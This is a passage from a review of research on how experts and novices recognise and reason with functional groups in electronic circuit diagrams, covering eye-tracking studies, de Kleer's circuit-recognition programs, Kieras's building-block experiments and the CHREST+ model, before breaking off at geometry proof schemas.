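The guidelines may have only a modest effect. On the repair task, the novices already followed a plan but made little progress. The guidelines also rely on knowledge that students may not have. Under one of them, students check whether several parts form "a voltage divider, an amplifier, a counter, or the like", which is hard to do without having learned what those look like. The instruction to look for groups may therefore mainly help students who already know some.

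### Where people look

In the study by Burroughs and colleagues, technicians usually began a drawing at the upper left and on the outer edge of the circuit. The researchers also noted whether the first component was part of a closed loop or a branch. Fewer than half of the components in the schematics were in branches, but nearly two-thirds of the first components in the memory task were (97 of 150). Signals in a schematic conventionally run from left to right, so an outer branch at the upper left would often be a good place to start tracing a signal. However, these technicians were only reproducing the drawings and may not have been trying to trace one.

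In *Comparing Experts and Novices in Solving Electrical Circuit Problems*, Rosengrant, Thomson and Mzoughi (2009) used an eye-tracker to record where two physics lecturers and nine students from an introductory course looked while answering questions about four circuits. The questions were about the circuits' total resistance and the current and voltage at different points. The eye-tracker gave usable data for six of the nine students.

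Everyone began by looking back and forth between pairs of resistors that could be combined. The lecturers then moved on to the whole circuit, while the students spent longer going between the pairs. The lecturers also kept looking back at the circuit as they worked, which the students seldom did. On one circuit, the eyes of the lecturer who taught electronics seemed to follow the path of the current, while the students' eyes took the shortest line from one resistor to the next. The lecturer's pattern comes from one person, but it looks very like the tracing that the Perceptronics experts described aloud.

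One error in this study separates recognising a group from reasoning with it. The simplest circuit had two resistors, marked 8 and 16, in parallel, meaning that current could flow through either. All the students recognised the arrangement. Some of them nevertheless added the two values and got 24, which is the rule for resistors in series, where the same current flows through both. For resistors in parallel the rule is

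1/*R* = 1/8 + 1/16,

which gives an *R* of about 5.3. These students had the right group and the right name for it, and still got an answer more than four times too large.

Someone who knows the rule can replace the pair with a single resistor of 5.3 and treat it as a black box, a part whose behaviour they can predict from its inputs without looking inside. Both lecturers did this on paper, redrawing at least one circuit in a simpler form and writing in the value of every resistor. Only two of the nine students redrew a circuit, and both left out some of the values. The Perceptronics plan used redrawing as a control activity that might only make the drawing familiar. The lecturers, however, were merging parts as they drew, whereas just copying a layout could well be useless for understanding.

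Eye movements also give some idea of how hard people are thinking. In *Uncovering Expertise-Related Differences in Troubleshooting Performance*, Van Gog, Paas and van Merrienboer (2005) had 26 students repair simulated circuits and compared the five most efficient with the five least efficient. The circuit they analysed had three lamps rated at up to 9 volts but only a 3-volt battery, and its switch short-circuited one of the lamps.

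Before touching anything, the stronger students spent a larger share of their time looking the circuit over than the weaker students did, and looked more at a component involved in one of the main faults. Their fixations, the pauses of the eye on one point, were shorter than the weaker students' at this stage but longer while they were working out what was wrong. Van Gog and colleagues had expected them to be shorter at every stage, since long fixations tend to go with difficult thinking. Perhaps the stronger students took in the circuit easily and saved their effort for the diagnosis. After their first change, they again spent a larger share of their time evaluating the result and choosing the next step, much like the experts at Perceptronics.

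This would fit one explanation Van Gog and colleagues give for why chunks help with problems. If a functional unit takes up one place in short-term memory instead of four, more room is left for reasoning. They also say that an expert who knows a piece of equipment well can take a shortcut by remembering earlier failures with the same symptoms, much as a chess master thinks of moves by recognizing patterns. On unfamiliar equipment, even an expert has to build a picture of how the system works. The eye-tracking results don't test either idea directly, because nobody measured the students' chunks. The groups were also tiny and differed in education. All five stronger students were in higher education, while four of the weaker ones were still at school.

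### One resistor, two jobs

A technician who can recognise a group may still have to work out what it does in a particular circuit. De Kleer's 1977 paper gives the example of a resistor in an emitter-coupled pair, a common arrangement of two transistors. A transistor uses a small signal to control a larger current. The currents from the two transistors join at one point, so the circuit can respond to the difference between two input signals.

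A resistor between the power source and one of the transistors serves as a load. When the current through that transistor changes, the voltage across the resistor changes in proportion, and the next part of the circuit can use this voltage as a signal. The same kind of resistor, placed between the meeting point and ground, serves as a simple current source, which keeps the total current nearly constant. If this resistor has 10 volts across it and the signal changes that by 0.1 volts, the total current changes by only 1%, so when one transistor carries more current, the other carries less.

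The two resistors have the same symbol and obey the same law, and each connects to a transistor. Only their position in the wiring makes one a load and the other a current source. Egan and Schwartz printed this positional information on their answer sheets.

The computer program in de Kleer's *Causal and Teleological Reasoning in Circuit Recognition* (1979) handles this problem in two stages. It starts with a list of components and connections. In the causal stage, it works out how the components' behaviour combines to produce the behaviour of the whole circuit. The calculation is qualitative, so it tracks rises and falls instead of exact values. A later program of de Kleer's, which Davies (1999) summarises, does this by disturbing an input and following the effect from each component to its neighbours.

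Because the calculation is rough, it often leaves several possible explanations of how the circuit works. If each of 20 components could play any of three roles, there would be 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Causal analysis rules out most of them. In the second stage, the program compares the remaining explanations with a set of common circuit functions and rejects any that leave a component without a suitable purpose. According to de Kleer, this removed all the remaining ambiguity.

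The method assumes that a competent designer made the circuit and had a reason for every part. Even then, de Kleer calls the result a rationalisation, which doesn't guarantee that the circuit works. His 1977 paper gives the example of an amplifier with an extra wire that short-circuits its output. The familiar pattern would mislead here because the components and most of the connections match the stored pattern for an amplifier, and the program would probably find the fault only when it checked the behaviour. Repair technicians face a similar problem all the time, since a faulty rectifier still looks like a rectifier on the schematic.

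A part can also have more than one job. One power supply may serve many units, and a single capacitor can act as both the output of one amplifier stage and the input of the next. De Kleer therefore gave up the idea that each part belongs to exactly one larger unit. Scoring recall chunks requires something close to that idea, because the score depends on whether each step stays inside a unit or leaves it.

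A technician can know what a unit does without knowing how it does it. A NAND gate, for example, is a digital circuit whose output is off only when all its inputs are on. A technician can identify a two-input NAND gate by trying all four input combinations. But in the version de Kleer discusses, this test wouldn't show that one transistor does the logic while the other only amplifies the result. A technician can use the gate without knowing this, but needs to know it to alter the gate.

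Readers of attribution graphs would probably run into the same problems, though this is an inference from circuits. A familiar arrangement of features could have a different effect in another graph, depending on its inputs and outputs. De Kleer's way of settling doubtful cases wouldn't be safe to use here, because nobody assigned each feature a purpose when the network was trained, so a reader couldn't reject an explanation just because it left some nodes without a function.

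## Teaching students building-block circuits: the 1991 Michigan experiments

The technicians in these studies already knew the common functional units, but they also had more schooling and experience than the novices, so the studies can't show how much of their advantage came from knowing the units. A more direct test is to teach the units to only some students, then give all the students a larger circuit to understand. *Human Learning of Schemas from Explanations in Practical Electronics* (Kieras, 1991) reports two experiments of this kind at the University of Michigan. The US Office of Naval Research paid for them, as it had for the Perceptronics work.

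Navy textbooks already taught electronics this way. They introduced each building-block circuit, a small standard circuit, with a drawing and an explanation of how it worked, then reused it inside larger circuits in later chapters. The explanation often traced the effects of a change, such as a rise in the input voltage, through to the output. Kieras calls what the student learns a schema. It is roughly a chunk that also includes a prediction, so the student can recognise the circuit in a drawing and knows what it will do when its input changes.

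Psychologists had long claimed that schemas make new material easier to understand, but most of their evidence came from tests of memory and classification. It was also unclear whether students could learn a building block from one explanation and use it within the hour, as a training course expects. Ahn, Mooney and Brewer had found in *Schema Acquisition from One Example* that people could sometimes learn a general pattern from a single example. According to Mooney and Ahn's abstract in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Models of Complex Human Learning* (Wilkins, 1989), this depended on how much people already knew. People learning about the potlatch, a ceremony of Indigenous peoples of the American Northwest, needed only one example to learn the parts they could explain as a way for the host to gain status, but several to learn the parts that were only ritual. A student who doesn't see why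 an amplifier needs each of its components may likewise need more than one example.

### A program that learns from explanations

For a 1990 dissertation, John Mayer, who worked with Kieras, wrote a computer program that learned circuits from explanations like those in the textbooks. The program predicted how much the building blocks should help people.

Both the program and the experiments used circuits with vacuum tubes, an older technology that few students in 1991 knew anything about. A triode is a vacuum tube with three terminals: the cathode, the grid and the plate. Current passes between the cathode and the plate, and raising the voltage on the grid lowers the tube's resistance to that current.

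The building block called a cathode-bias amplifier has one resistor between the power supply and the tube's plate, and another between the cathode and ground. The supply voltage divides between the first resistor and the tube in proportion to their resistances. Suppose the supply is 300 volts, the first resistor and the tube have equal resistance, and the cathode resistor is small enough to ignore. The plate is then at 150 volts. If a rise in voltage at the grid halves the tube's resistance, the plate drops to 100 volts. The output moves in the opposite direction to the input, and by a larger amount. In a two-stage amplifier, the plate of the first tube connects to the grid of the second, which amplifies the signal again and returns it to its original direction.

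Mayer's program couldn't read drawings or English. It worked from hand-translated statements that listed the components, their connections and the events in the explanation. Learning a circuit took three steps:

1. The program compared the list of components and connections with the circuits it had already learned, and noted any matches.
2. It took the first event in the explanation as given, for example that the input voltage rises, and worked out the consequences in cycles. In each cycle, it applied every rule that fitted the current state of the circuit. It went on until it had derived the next event in the explanation, then the one after that, and so on to the end. This also filled in any steps that the textbook had left out.
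3. It stored two new rules. One recognises the circuit from its components and connections. The other supplies all the later events at once when the first event occurs.

A program that has already learned the cathode-bias amplifier needs fewer cycles for the two-stage amplifier. When the input rises, the stored rule immediately gives both the fall in the first tube's resistance and the fall in its plate voltage, so the program doesn't have to derive one and then the other. Learning the building blocks first reduced the number of cycles for three of the four larger circuits Mayer tried. The fourth was a voltmeter, whose explanation compares two steady states instead of following a change, so the program needed no cycles for it either way.

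Searching a drawing for known circuits reduced the number of cycles but not necessarily the computer time, because the search could take longer than the cycles it saved. Kieras considers cycles the better measure for comparison with people, since many psychological theories assume that a person checks a situation against all their stored rules at once, without taking extra time.

The program also mistakenly learned to recognise a cathode-bias amplifier by only the tube and the resistor above it. It omitted the cathode resistor because the explanation had not included that part. Mayer suggested that the program should have kept every component in the drawing, reasoning that designers of such economical circuits leave out parts they don't need.

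### Fewer attempts, but little gain in reading time

The first experiment had three groups of 18 engineering students. They had all taken physics but not electronics, and began with lessons on voltage, current and the components. One group then went straight to four larger circuits: a two-stage amplifier, a voltmeter, a basic voltage regulator and a stabilised voltage regulator. A second group studied four building blocks first. The third group did the same, but each larger circuit also came with a description that pointed out its building blocks.

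For each circuit, students read an introduction and an explanation, with the drawing always in view, and then answered multiple-choice questions. If they got one wrong, they could reread the explanation and try again. The whole session took one to two hours.

The more help students had with the building blocks, the fewer attempts they needed per question (p = .04). Reading times also fell, but less reliably. For total reading time, including rereading after mistakes, the difference between the groups with the most help and no help just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .052). The evidence for a trend across all three groups was weaker (p = .11). The drop in time for the first reading alone, which is closest to what Mayer's program did, could easily have been chance (p > .3).

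The reduction in attempts was clear for the voltmeter and the stabilised regulator, but absent for the two-stage amplifier and the basic regulator. Students could answer the questions about the amplifier by finding the matching sentence in the explanation. The basic regulator had only three questions. One depended on remembering a component from the start of the session, and another had nothing to do with the building blocks.

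Kieras also compared the students with Mayer's program. For the groups with the most and the least help, the average total reading time for each circuit roughly followed the line

reading time in seconds = 59.5 + 8.7 × number of cycles.

This accounted for 79% of the variation, but there were only eight data points, two for each circuit. A complicated circuit takes more cycles to simulate and more time to read about, whether or not anyone has learned its parts, so much of the fit may come from differences between the circuits. The program also predicted no benefit for the voltmeter, one of the two circuits where students with building blocks clearly needed fewer attempts.

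A more basic problem is that the students who learned the building blocks had studied four more circuits than the others before reaching the larger ones. Kieras knew this and wanted only to see whether any effect would appear. The extra practice with vacuum tubes could explain why these students needed fewer attempts, even if it didn't matter which circuits they had practised on. Practice could also explain why students read about the stabilised regulator faster than about the basic one, since everyone studied the circuits in the same order, with the stabilised regulator last. Kieras thinks they were reusing what they had learned from the basic regulator.

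### When a part can be a black box

Looking back at the materials, Kieras noticed that knowing the building blocks was enough to follow the explanations or answer the questions only when a student could treat each block as a black box.

The basic regulator, which holds its output voltage steady, allows this because it divides cleanly into three familiar parts. A voltage divider passes a fixed fraction of the output voltage to an amplifier, which strengthens and reverses any change in the voltage it receives. A series controller, a tube in the path of the main current, lets more or less of the supply voltage through. If the regulator's output starts to fall, the divider's voltage falls, the amplifier's output rises, and the controller lets more voltage through, which brings the regulator's output back up. A student can work this out from three rules about inputs and outputs.

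The stabilised regulator works in a similar way, but a special tube holds the cathode of the amplifying triode at a constant voltage. The building block the students had learned has an ordinary resistor in that position. The description they received called the arrangement a cathode-bias amplifier with the special tube "serving as the cathode resistor". But the special tube also belongs to another building block, the regulator tube circuit, so the stabilised regulator can't be divided into separate familiar parts. To see why it works, a student has to look inside the supposed amplifier and compare the changing voltage on the grid with the fixed one on the cathode. De Kleer had met the same difficulty with the capacitor that belongs to two amplifier stages.

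A circuit can divide cleanly into building blocks and still be explained component by component. The two-stage amplifier is two cathode-bias amplifiers in a row, but its explanation in the first experiment described how the resistance of each tube changed. A student who knew only that an amplifier reverses and enlarges a change in voltage could have predicted the output, but could not have confirmed each statement in the text. Some of the questions were also about events inside a building block.

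Kieras concluded that learned circuits should help most when the circuit, the explanation and the questions all let the student use black boxes. This is sensible, but the first experiment gives it little support. The basic regulator showed no benefit, even though it divides cleanly into black boxes, while the stabilised regulator, which doesn't, showed one of the clearest benefits. But the questions varied too much between circuits for this to count heavily against the idea.

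### Irrelevant building blocks as a control

For the second experiment, Kieras rewrote the materials so that, as far as possible, black-box knowledge would be enough. He kept the two-stage amplifier and the voltmeter, replaced the two earlier regulators with an adjustable voltage regulator, and added a bistable circuit, which can rest in either of two states. The explanations now followed changes from each building block's input to its output and on to the next block. Every question described a change and asked whether a certain voltage would increase, decrease or stay the same.

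One group of 15 students learned building blocks that appeared in the larger circuits. Another group of 15 learned real vacuum-tube circuits that didn't appear in them, such as a relay driver and a neon indicator. This dealt with the main weakness of the first experiment, because this time both groups practised on small circuits before they saw the large ones.

Both groups also got a short description with each larger circuit. For the two-stage amplifier, the relevant group read which components made up each amplifier and how they connected. The irrelevant group read that the circuit was rarely used in practice but worked well with transistors, which was true but didn't help with the questions. Students could read each explanation only once. They had one attempt at each question, so they could no longer guess until they were right.

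The relevant building blocks made no difference to accuracy. The test could hardly have detected a small difference, because 40% of the students got at least two-thirds of the questions wrong, which is no better than guessing among three answers. Times for reading the explanations didn't differ reliably either (p > .2).

Students who had learned the relevant building blocks answered faster on every circuit except the bistable one. The overall difference across all four circuits was not significant (p > .1). It became significant only when Kieras left out the bistable circuit (p = .036), and this result is less convincing than the p-value suggests because Kieras left out the circuit after seeing the results. However, the same pattern appeared when Kieras counted only correct answers, so the faster group wasn't simply giving up sooner.

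Kieras suggests that the bistable circuit's more complicated drawing kept students from seeing the familiar parts, even with a description to help them. Another possible reason is that such a circuit normally consists of two amplifiers that feed each other, so a student who recognised both would still have to follow each change around a loop.

The most surprising result was that, among the 18 students who did better than guessing, those with relevant building blocks spent longer on each introduction, averaging 86 seconds compared with 65 for the others (p = .037). The students with building blocks were probably using the description to work out which tube and which resistors in the drawing made up each amplifier. The other group's description was only a fact about the circuit, so they had nothing to match to the drawing.

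Kieras compares this to the computer time that Mayer's program spent searching for known circuits. It suggests that, for beginners at least, recognising a building block takes time, contrary to the assumption behind counting only cycles. The extra time might still be worthwhile if a student answers many questions about the same circuit, because the student has to do the matching only once.

The design does not show how much the building blocks helped by themselves, because the relevant group had both learned the parts and been told where to find them. In the first experiment, students who had learned the parts but got no description usually fell between the other two groups, but the data were too noisy to show how much the descriptions added.

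### Why the gain was small

Kieras called the benefit "surprisingly mild" and tried to explain it with a second computer model, which simulates how a person answers a question about a circuit. The model first identifies known building blocks and works out which points have higher voltages than others. It then uses if-then rules to trace the effects of the change described in the question. One rule is that if the voltage on a triode's grid rises, the tube's resistance falls. Another carries a change in voltage along a wire.

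When the model recognises an amplifier, it applies a single rule in place of the basic rules for what happens inside. Mayer's program had kept applying the basic rules alongside the learned ones, but this model treats each recognised building block as a black box. The model makes the following inferences when the voltage rises at the first grid of the two-stage amplifier.

| With basic rules only | With the amplifier rule |
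|---|---|
| First tube's resistance falls | |
| First tube's plate voltage falls | First tube's plate voltage falls |
| Second tube's grid voltage falls | Second tube's grid voltage falls |
| Second tube's resistance rises | |
| Second tube's plate voltage, the output, rises | Second tube's plate voltage, the output, rises |

The amplifier rule replaces two basic inferences with one and leaves the step along the wire between the tubes unchanged, so five steps become three. In general, a building block that takes *k* inferences to work through saves *k* − 1 of them each time it appears. An amplifier with one tube saves only one, which leaves little room for a large benefit. A building block with a longer chain of events inside should save more, though Kieras didn't test this.

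The saving also depends on when people stop tracing the circuit. Kieras made two versions of the model before comparing either with the students' times. One stops as soon as it has the answer, and the other answers only after tracing every change in the circuit. If the question is what happens to the voltage on the second tube's grid, the first version can stop halfway through the circuit, while the second continues to the output. The version that stops early predicts a large benefit from knowing the building blocks. The exhaustive version predicts a smaller one because much of its time goes on changes irrelevant to the question.

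The students' times fitted the exhaustive version better. Across 19 average times for correctly answered questions, it accounted for 34% of the variation, and the version that stops early for only 2%. The fitted line was

answer time in seconds = 5.38 + 0.63 × number of cycles.

On this line, cutting a question from 30 cycles to 25 would save about three seconds out of 24.

The students may have had good reason to keep tracing. "Stays the same" was one of the possible answers, and a student can't be sure that a voltage won't change without tracing every effect that might reach it. The students also knew they had only one attempt. Readers who are more confident, or for whom a mistake matters less, might stop earlier and gain more from the same knowledge.

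The exhaustive version is still only a rough description of what the students did, since it leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Its rules are also too slow, at 0.63 seconds each, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 seconds in similar models of simple tasks. Kieras suggests that people trace a circuit one point at a time, whereas the model can update every point at once. His suggestion agrees with how the experts at Perceptronics worked.

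### One or two hours of training

Some of the noise in these experiments would be hard to avoid. Kieras had trouble finding students who knew enough physics but no electronics and were willing to work through difficult material. There are few realistic circuits of a suitable size, and each allows only a few different questions that depend on its building blocks. If students answered many questions about the same circuit, they would soon remember the answers instead of working them out.

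The low scores could also mean that many students hadn't properly learned the building blocks. In the second experiment, they had to get every question on a building block right before moving on, but they could repeat the material as often as needed, so some may have passed without understanding much. A student who only half remembers how an amplifier works gains little from finding two of them in a drawing.

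Knowing the building blocks may help more with finding faults than with predicting voltages. Dounas-Frazer, Van De Bogart and colleagues (2016) describe a common way of finding faults, called split-half, in *Investigating the role of model-based reasoning while troubleshooting an electric circuit*. A person tests a system at its midpoint to find out which half contains the fault. In a two-stage amplifier, the natural midpoint is the wire between the stages. If the signal there is right, the fault is probably in the second stage, so a technician can check that stage first. But the technician has to see where one stage ends and the next begins. The Michigan students never had to find a fault, so the experiments couldn't measure this benefit. The textbooks that Kieras drew on didn't prepare people well for fault-finding either. They were meant for maintenance trainees but mostly explained why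 designers had built the circuits as they had.

The training was also much shorter than a real course. The Navy's basic electronics series ran to about 600 pages, after a similar amount on basic electricity. The Michigan students learned a few small circuits and had to use them in the same session. With more practice, a student might recognise an amplifier at a glance, without the extra 21 seconds, and trust the prediction enough to stop tracing once the answer was clear. The experiments did not test this, because each student came for only one session.

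## How circuit chunks are learned: a computer model and student data

Kieras's students learned their building blocks from written explanations. People can also pick up patterns by working through one circuit after another. Peter Lane, Peter Cheng and Fernand Gobet, then at the University of Nottingham, wrote CHREST+, a computer model of this kind of learning. They compared it with six people who were learning to solve circuit problems by drawing.

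### Circuits drawn as boxes

The six people used AVOW diagrams, which Cheng invented for teaching electricity. The name stands for amps, volts, ohms and watts, the units of current, voltage, resistance and power. Each resistor is drawn as a box whose width is the current through the resistor and whose height is the voltage across it. The slope of the box's diagonal gives the resistance (*r* = *V*/*I*), and the area gives the power (*P* = *V* × *I*).

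Resistors in series carry the same current, so their boxes have the same width and are stacked. Resistors in parallel have the same voltage across them, so their boxes have the same height and go side by side. One example uses a 48-volt battery and resistors of 8 and 16 ohms, the values that misled some students in the eye-tracking study.

| | Width (amps) | Height (volts) | Slope (ohms) | Area (watts) |
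|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In series:** 8-ohm box | 2 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 16-ohm box | 2 | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| Whole diagram | 2 | 48 | 24 | 96 |
| **In parallel:** 8-ohm box | 6 | 48 | 8 | 288 |
| 16-ohm box | 3 | 48 | 16 | 144 |
| Whole diagram | 9 | 48 | 5.3 | 432 |

Those students' mistake of adding the two values for a parallel pair should be harder to make with boxes. Putting a second box beside the first makes the diagram wider but no taller, so its diagonal must be less steep than that of either box.

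A finished diagram must be a rectangle with no gaps or overlaps. Any group of boxes that forms a rectangle can therefore stand for a single resistor, much as the physics lecturers replaced a pair of resistors with one when they redrew a circuit.

A student can draw much the same diagram whichever quantity is unknown, whereas algebra needs different steps for different problems. Suppose a 12-volt battery supplies two 1-ohm resistors in parallel, followed by a third in series. Each resistor's box must be a square, because its slope, which represents resistance, is 1. The student can draw two small squares side by side, at any size, and a large square underneath that is as wide as both. The whole diagram is three small squares high, which represents 12 volts, so each small square is 4 volts high and 4 amps wide. The diagram is two small squares wide, so the total current is 8 amps. Lane, Cheng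 and Gobet (1999), in *Learning Perceptual Schemas to Avoid the Utility Problem*, count 12 quantities in this circuit, any of which could be the unknown.

In an experiment in Cheng's *Electrifying diagrams for learning* (2002), students who used AVOW diagrams learned more than those who used equations, and were better at solving complex, unfamiliar problems.

### A tree of tests

*Predicting Perceptual Chunks with a Computational Model of Problem Solving with Diagrams* (Lane, Gobet and Cheng, 2000) describes CHREST+, an extension of CHREST, the pattern-learning model from chess research. A simulated eye takes in a small part of a drawing at a time, moving, for example, from top to bottom or along the lines. The input is a description rather than an image. It lists the resistors in view and their connections or, for an AVOW diagram, the boxes and how they line up. The model learns only this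 layout and uses the numbers later to work out how long to draw each line.

The model's long-term memory is a tree in which each node can hold a chunk and each branch has a test, such as whether the pattern includes a single resistor. Given a new pattern, the model starts at the top of the tree and follows any branch whose test the pattern passes, until it can go no further. It then compares the pattern with the chunk at the node where it stops. If they match, it adds any missing details to the chunk (familiarisation). If they don't, it adds a new branch and an empty node (discrimination).

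Suppose the tree already has a chunk for two resistors in parallel, and the eye reaches the three-resistor circuit above. The model sorts the circuit to the node for the parallel pair, but the third resistor doesn't match. The model then sorts this resistor through the tree separately, reaches the chunk for a single resistor, and uses that chunk as the test on a new branch below the pair. The new node starts empty, and familiarisation fills it in. Because the tests are chunks, a model with more experience can check for several components at once.

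The short-term store holds four chunks. One of them, the "hypothesis", is the largest chunk the model has assembled so far. After each glance, the model combines what it has just recognised with the hypothesis and sends the result through the tree as if it had seen everything in one glance. This lets the model learn circuits that are too big to take in at once.

During training, the model receives a circuit and then the correct AVOW diagram. When the short-term store contains a chunk from each, the model connects the two in long-term memory with an "equivalence link". In the 1999 version that Lane and colleagues describe in *Problem Solving with Diagrams*, the model made this link only when it had nothing more to learn about either pattern.

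To solve a new circuit, the model keeps adding glances until the combined pattern is unfamiliar. It then goes back to the last familiar pattern, draws the boxes linked to it, and starts again from the latest glance. If the familiar pattern has no link, the model moves up the tree to a smaller pattern that has one. In the three-resistor circuit, for example, it could draw the boxes for the parallel pair. Lane and colleagues hand-coded the routines that fit each piece into the diagram, as a substitute for the basic instruction that people receive.

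The tree also addresses a problem with Mayer's program, which could use more computer time looking for known circuits than it saved by finding them. Lane and colleagues don't claim that the tree removes this problem entirely, but they argue that looking up a pattern in a tree takes much less computation than checking it against every stored rule. If each test ruled out half of the remaining chunks, 16 tests would find one among 50,000.

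### Six people and nine resistors

Lane, Cheng and Gobet (2001) report the comparison with people in *Learning Perceptual Chunks for Problem Decomposition*. Two of the six participants had taken physics at A level, the exams that English students sit at about 18. After 15 minutes of training, each participant worked through 30 problems of increasing difficulty, with up to 12 resistors. They drew the diagrams on a computer, which recorded the time of every action, and saw the correct diagram after each attempt. The analysis covers only one nine-resistor circuit, the last before four problems of a more complex type.

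Lane and colleagues used pauses to work out how the participants had divided the circuit into chunks. They looked for peaks, which are pauses clearly longer than the ones just before and after, rather than setting a fixed limit like the 2 seconds in the chess research.

Cheng, McFadzean and Copeland, in *Drawing out the Temporal Signature of Induced Perceptual Chunks*, had tried this method on eight people who had learned to draw a set of simple line patterns, so the correct boundaries were already known. For every person, peaks found the boundaries better than a fixed limit chosen to suit that person. The peaks were still far from perfect, providing between 0.12 and 0.67 bits of information per line, compared with about 1 bit for perfect identification.

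In the circuit experiment, all six participants drew in bursts separated by longer pauses. Their bursts covered similar parts of the circuit, even though they worked in different orders. One began on the right of the diagram, another began on the left, and a third drew whole boxes one after another.

Lane and colleagues trained CHREST+ on the same problems. By the time it reached the nine-resistor circuit, it had learned 42 circuit chunks and 30 AVOW chunks, with 11 links between them. It divided the circuit into four chunks. If the participants had used the same four, a peak would have come just before each chunk, four per person and 24 in all.

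Of the 24 places, 17 had a clear peak. Lane and colleagues add two cases in which a participant started the whole drawing with one of the chunks, which makes 19 out of 24, or 79%. The 17 are better evidence, because people pause before starting a drawing whether or not they use chunks. The participants made 104 drawing actions, 29 of which came after a peak. If the peaks had been scattered at random, only about seven of the 24 places would have had one. So the model did much better than chance, though any sensible way of dividing the circuit might have done so too.

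The other 12 peaks came at the start, before drawing the outline of the whole diagram, while adding labels, or after an error. These explanations are reasonable, but Lane and colleagues don't say how much longer than its neighbours a pause had to be to count as a peak. Their judgement about which pauses to count may therefore have improved the fit.

The model also predicted five boundaries where there was no peak. One participant, for example, drew the second and third chunks without a long pause between them. Lane and colleagues suggest that participants sometimes planned two chunks ahead, whereas the model draws each chunk as soon as it finds it. The participant may also have merged the two chunks into one. In the line-pattern experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that the pause in the middle of a combined pattern tended to disappear once people had drawn the pattern many times.

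### Learning or visual form

The participants might have divided the circuit the same way without having learned any chunks, by grouping resistors that were close together or lined up. Egan and Schwartz had tested this possibility with their bogus groups.

Lane and colleagues raise this objection and use the model to answer it. When they trained CHREST+ on a single resistor, it split the nine-resistor circuit into nine pieces. After more extensive training, it could divide the same circuit into two. When they trained it on the problems that the participants had solved, it divided the circuit into four. The circuit was the same each time, so the differences must have come from the training.

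This argument is good for the model but weak for people. CHREST+ has no built-in tendency to group things that are lined up or look alike, so its groups have to come from learning, within the limits of what its eye takes in. People may have such a tendency. All six participants also had the same training, so the experiment couldn't show whether different training would have changed their groups. Lane and colleagues have shown that learning could produce groups much like the participants', but not that the participants' groups came from learning.

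*Graphical Production of Complex Abstract Diagrams* (Obaidellah and Cheng, 2009) gives evidence that visual form can produce this pattern of pauses. Five people drew an abstract figure over ten sessions. Its 56 lines formed 13 patterns, such as triangles and a large rectangle. In all 194 drawings, the typical pause was longer before the first line of a pattern than before the other lines. This was true even the first time people traced the figure, when they had never drawn it before and didn't need to remember anything. They already knew triangles and rectangles, but they couldn't yet have learned this figure. With practice, people who were copying the figure or drawing it from memory became less likely to leave a pattern unfinished and move to another.

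Reasoning could also produce the same groups. Cheng describes a common way of analysing circuits by dividing them into parts that each behave like a single resistor. Anyone who understands series and parallel connections can do this, even with a circuit unlike any they have seen. In an AVOW diagram, each of these parts becomes a complete rectangle, and it would be natural to pause after finishing one.

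A better test would be to give two groups of people different practice problems and then the same final circuit. If they had learned different chunks, they should divide the circuit differently, and CHREST+ could predict how. Kieras's second experiment varied the practice circuits, but measured speed and accuracy rather than how people divided a circuit. Researchers could also draw the final circuit in two layouts to see how much its appearance affects how people divide it.

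The evidence that people learn chunks in the way the model does is stronger for chess. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) describes a dispute about the small advantage that stronger players have on random boards. Vicente and Wang argued that these boards still had some structure, such as having only one white king, and expected the advantage to disappear if every piece was equally likely to be chosen. CHREST predicted that the advantage would only shrink, and an experiment by Gobet and Waters found an advantage close to the predicted size. Gobet helped develop the model, but the experiment could have contradicted its prediction.

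### What the model implies about practice

CHREST+ tends to learn small patterns first. They are near the top of the tree, and the model uses them as tests when it learns larger ones. According to Lane and colleagues, the model can grow a different tree if it is trained on the same examples in a different order. Two people who solved the same problems in different orders might therefore learn different chunks.

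Frequent patterns have an advantage because learning a chunk takes several steps, even though the model doesn't count how often it has met each pattern. One encounter may add only an empty node, and the model needs further encounters to fill in the chunk and link it to a solution. A pattern that appears only once may therefore never become useful. Small patterns also benefit from appearing inside larger ones. Each time the model works on the three-resistor circuit, for example, it may also develop its chunk for the parallel pair.

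Even after about 25 problems, at most 11 of the model's 42 circuit chunks could have had their own link to an AVOW diagram. For the rest, the model had to rely on the solution to some smaller part, so it could recognise many patterns that it couldn't yet solve as a whole.

*Learning-Based Constraints on Schemata* (Lane, Gobet and Cheng, 2000) compares CHREST with EUREKA, a program that learns to solve physics problems and gives frequent patterns a more direct advantage. If several stored patterns fit a new problem, EUREKA gives priority to the one that has fitted the most earlier problems. Because it stores solutions with problems, it can also learn to group problems by something that isn't visible in them, such as a force. CHREST groups things only by how they look. It can combine similar chunks into a template only when a chunk has links to at least five others like it. Learners may therefore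 need to see variations of a pattern as well as repetitions.

If people learn as CHREST+ does, a course should start with small circuits that recur inside larger ones and repeat them often. It should also show the solution while the student still has the problem in mind, because the model can link a circuit to its solution diagram only when both are in its short-term store. The participants worked through problems of increasing difficulty and saw the answer after each one. The experiment didn't test any other arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the order of the problems or the timing of the answers helped.

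Immediate answers would be hard to give people learning to read attribution graphs, though this is an inference from the model. A teacher can show a student the correct AVOW diagram for any practice circuit, but researchers seldom have a verified explanation of an attribution graph. Someone could learn to recognise a recurring arrangement of features without finding out what it does.

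## Reasoning with chunks in geometry diagrams

A person may recognise a group in a circuit without knowing what follows from it, like the students who saw two resistors in parallel and added their values. In school geometry, skilled people seem to learn the groups and what follows from them together. Kenneth Koedinger and John Anderson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, found that experts plan a proof by picking out familiar figures in the diagram, and that with each figure they recall a set of facts and the conditions for using them. *Abstract Planning and Perceptual Chunks* (1990) gives the full account, and a shorter paper, *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving* (Koedinger and Anderson, 1989), describes the same model and the evidence for it.

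A geometry proof starts from givens, which are statements assumed true in the problem, and works towards a goal. Each step in between must follow from earlier ones by a textbook rule, such as a definition, postulate or theorem. Most earlier computer models of geometry planned proofs one rule at a time, but Koedinger and Anderson were surprised to find that their experts did not.

### What a configuration schema contains

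They proposed that experts know diagram configuration schemas. Each schema has a figure (the configuration), a statement about the whole figure, several "part-statements" about its sides and angles, and a list of "ways-to-prove". Each way-to-prove is a small set of part-statements that is enough to prove everything else in the schema.

One schema covers two triangles that share a side. Call the shared side XW and the other two corners Y and Z. The whole-statement is that triangles XYW and XZW are congruent, meaning that they have the same shape and size. The part-statements are:

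1. Sides XY and XZ are equal.
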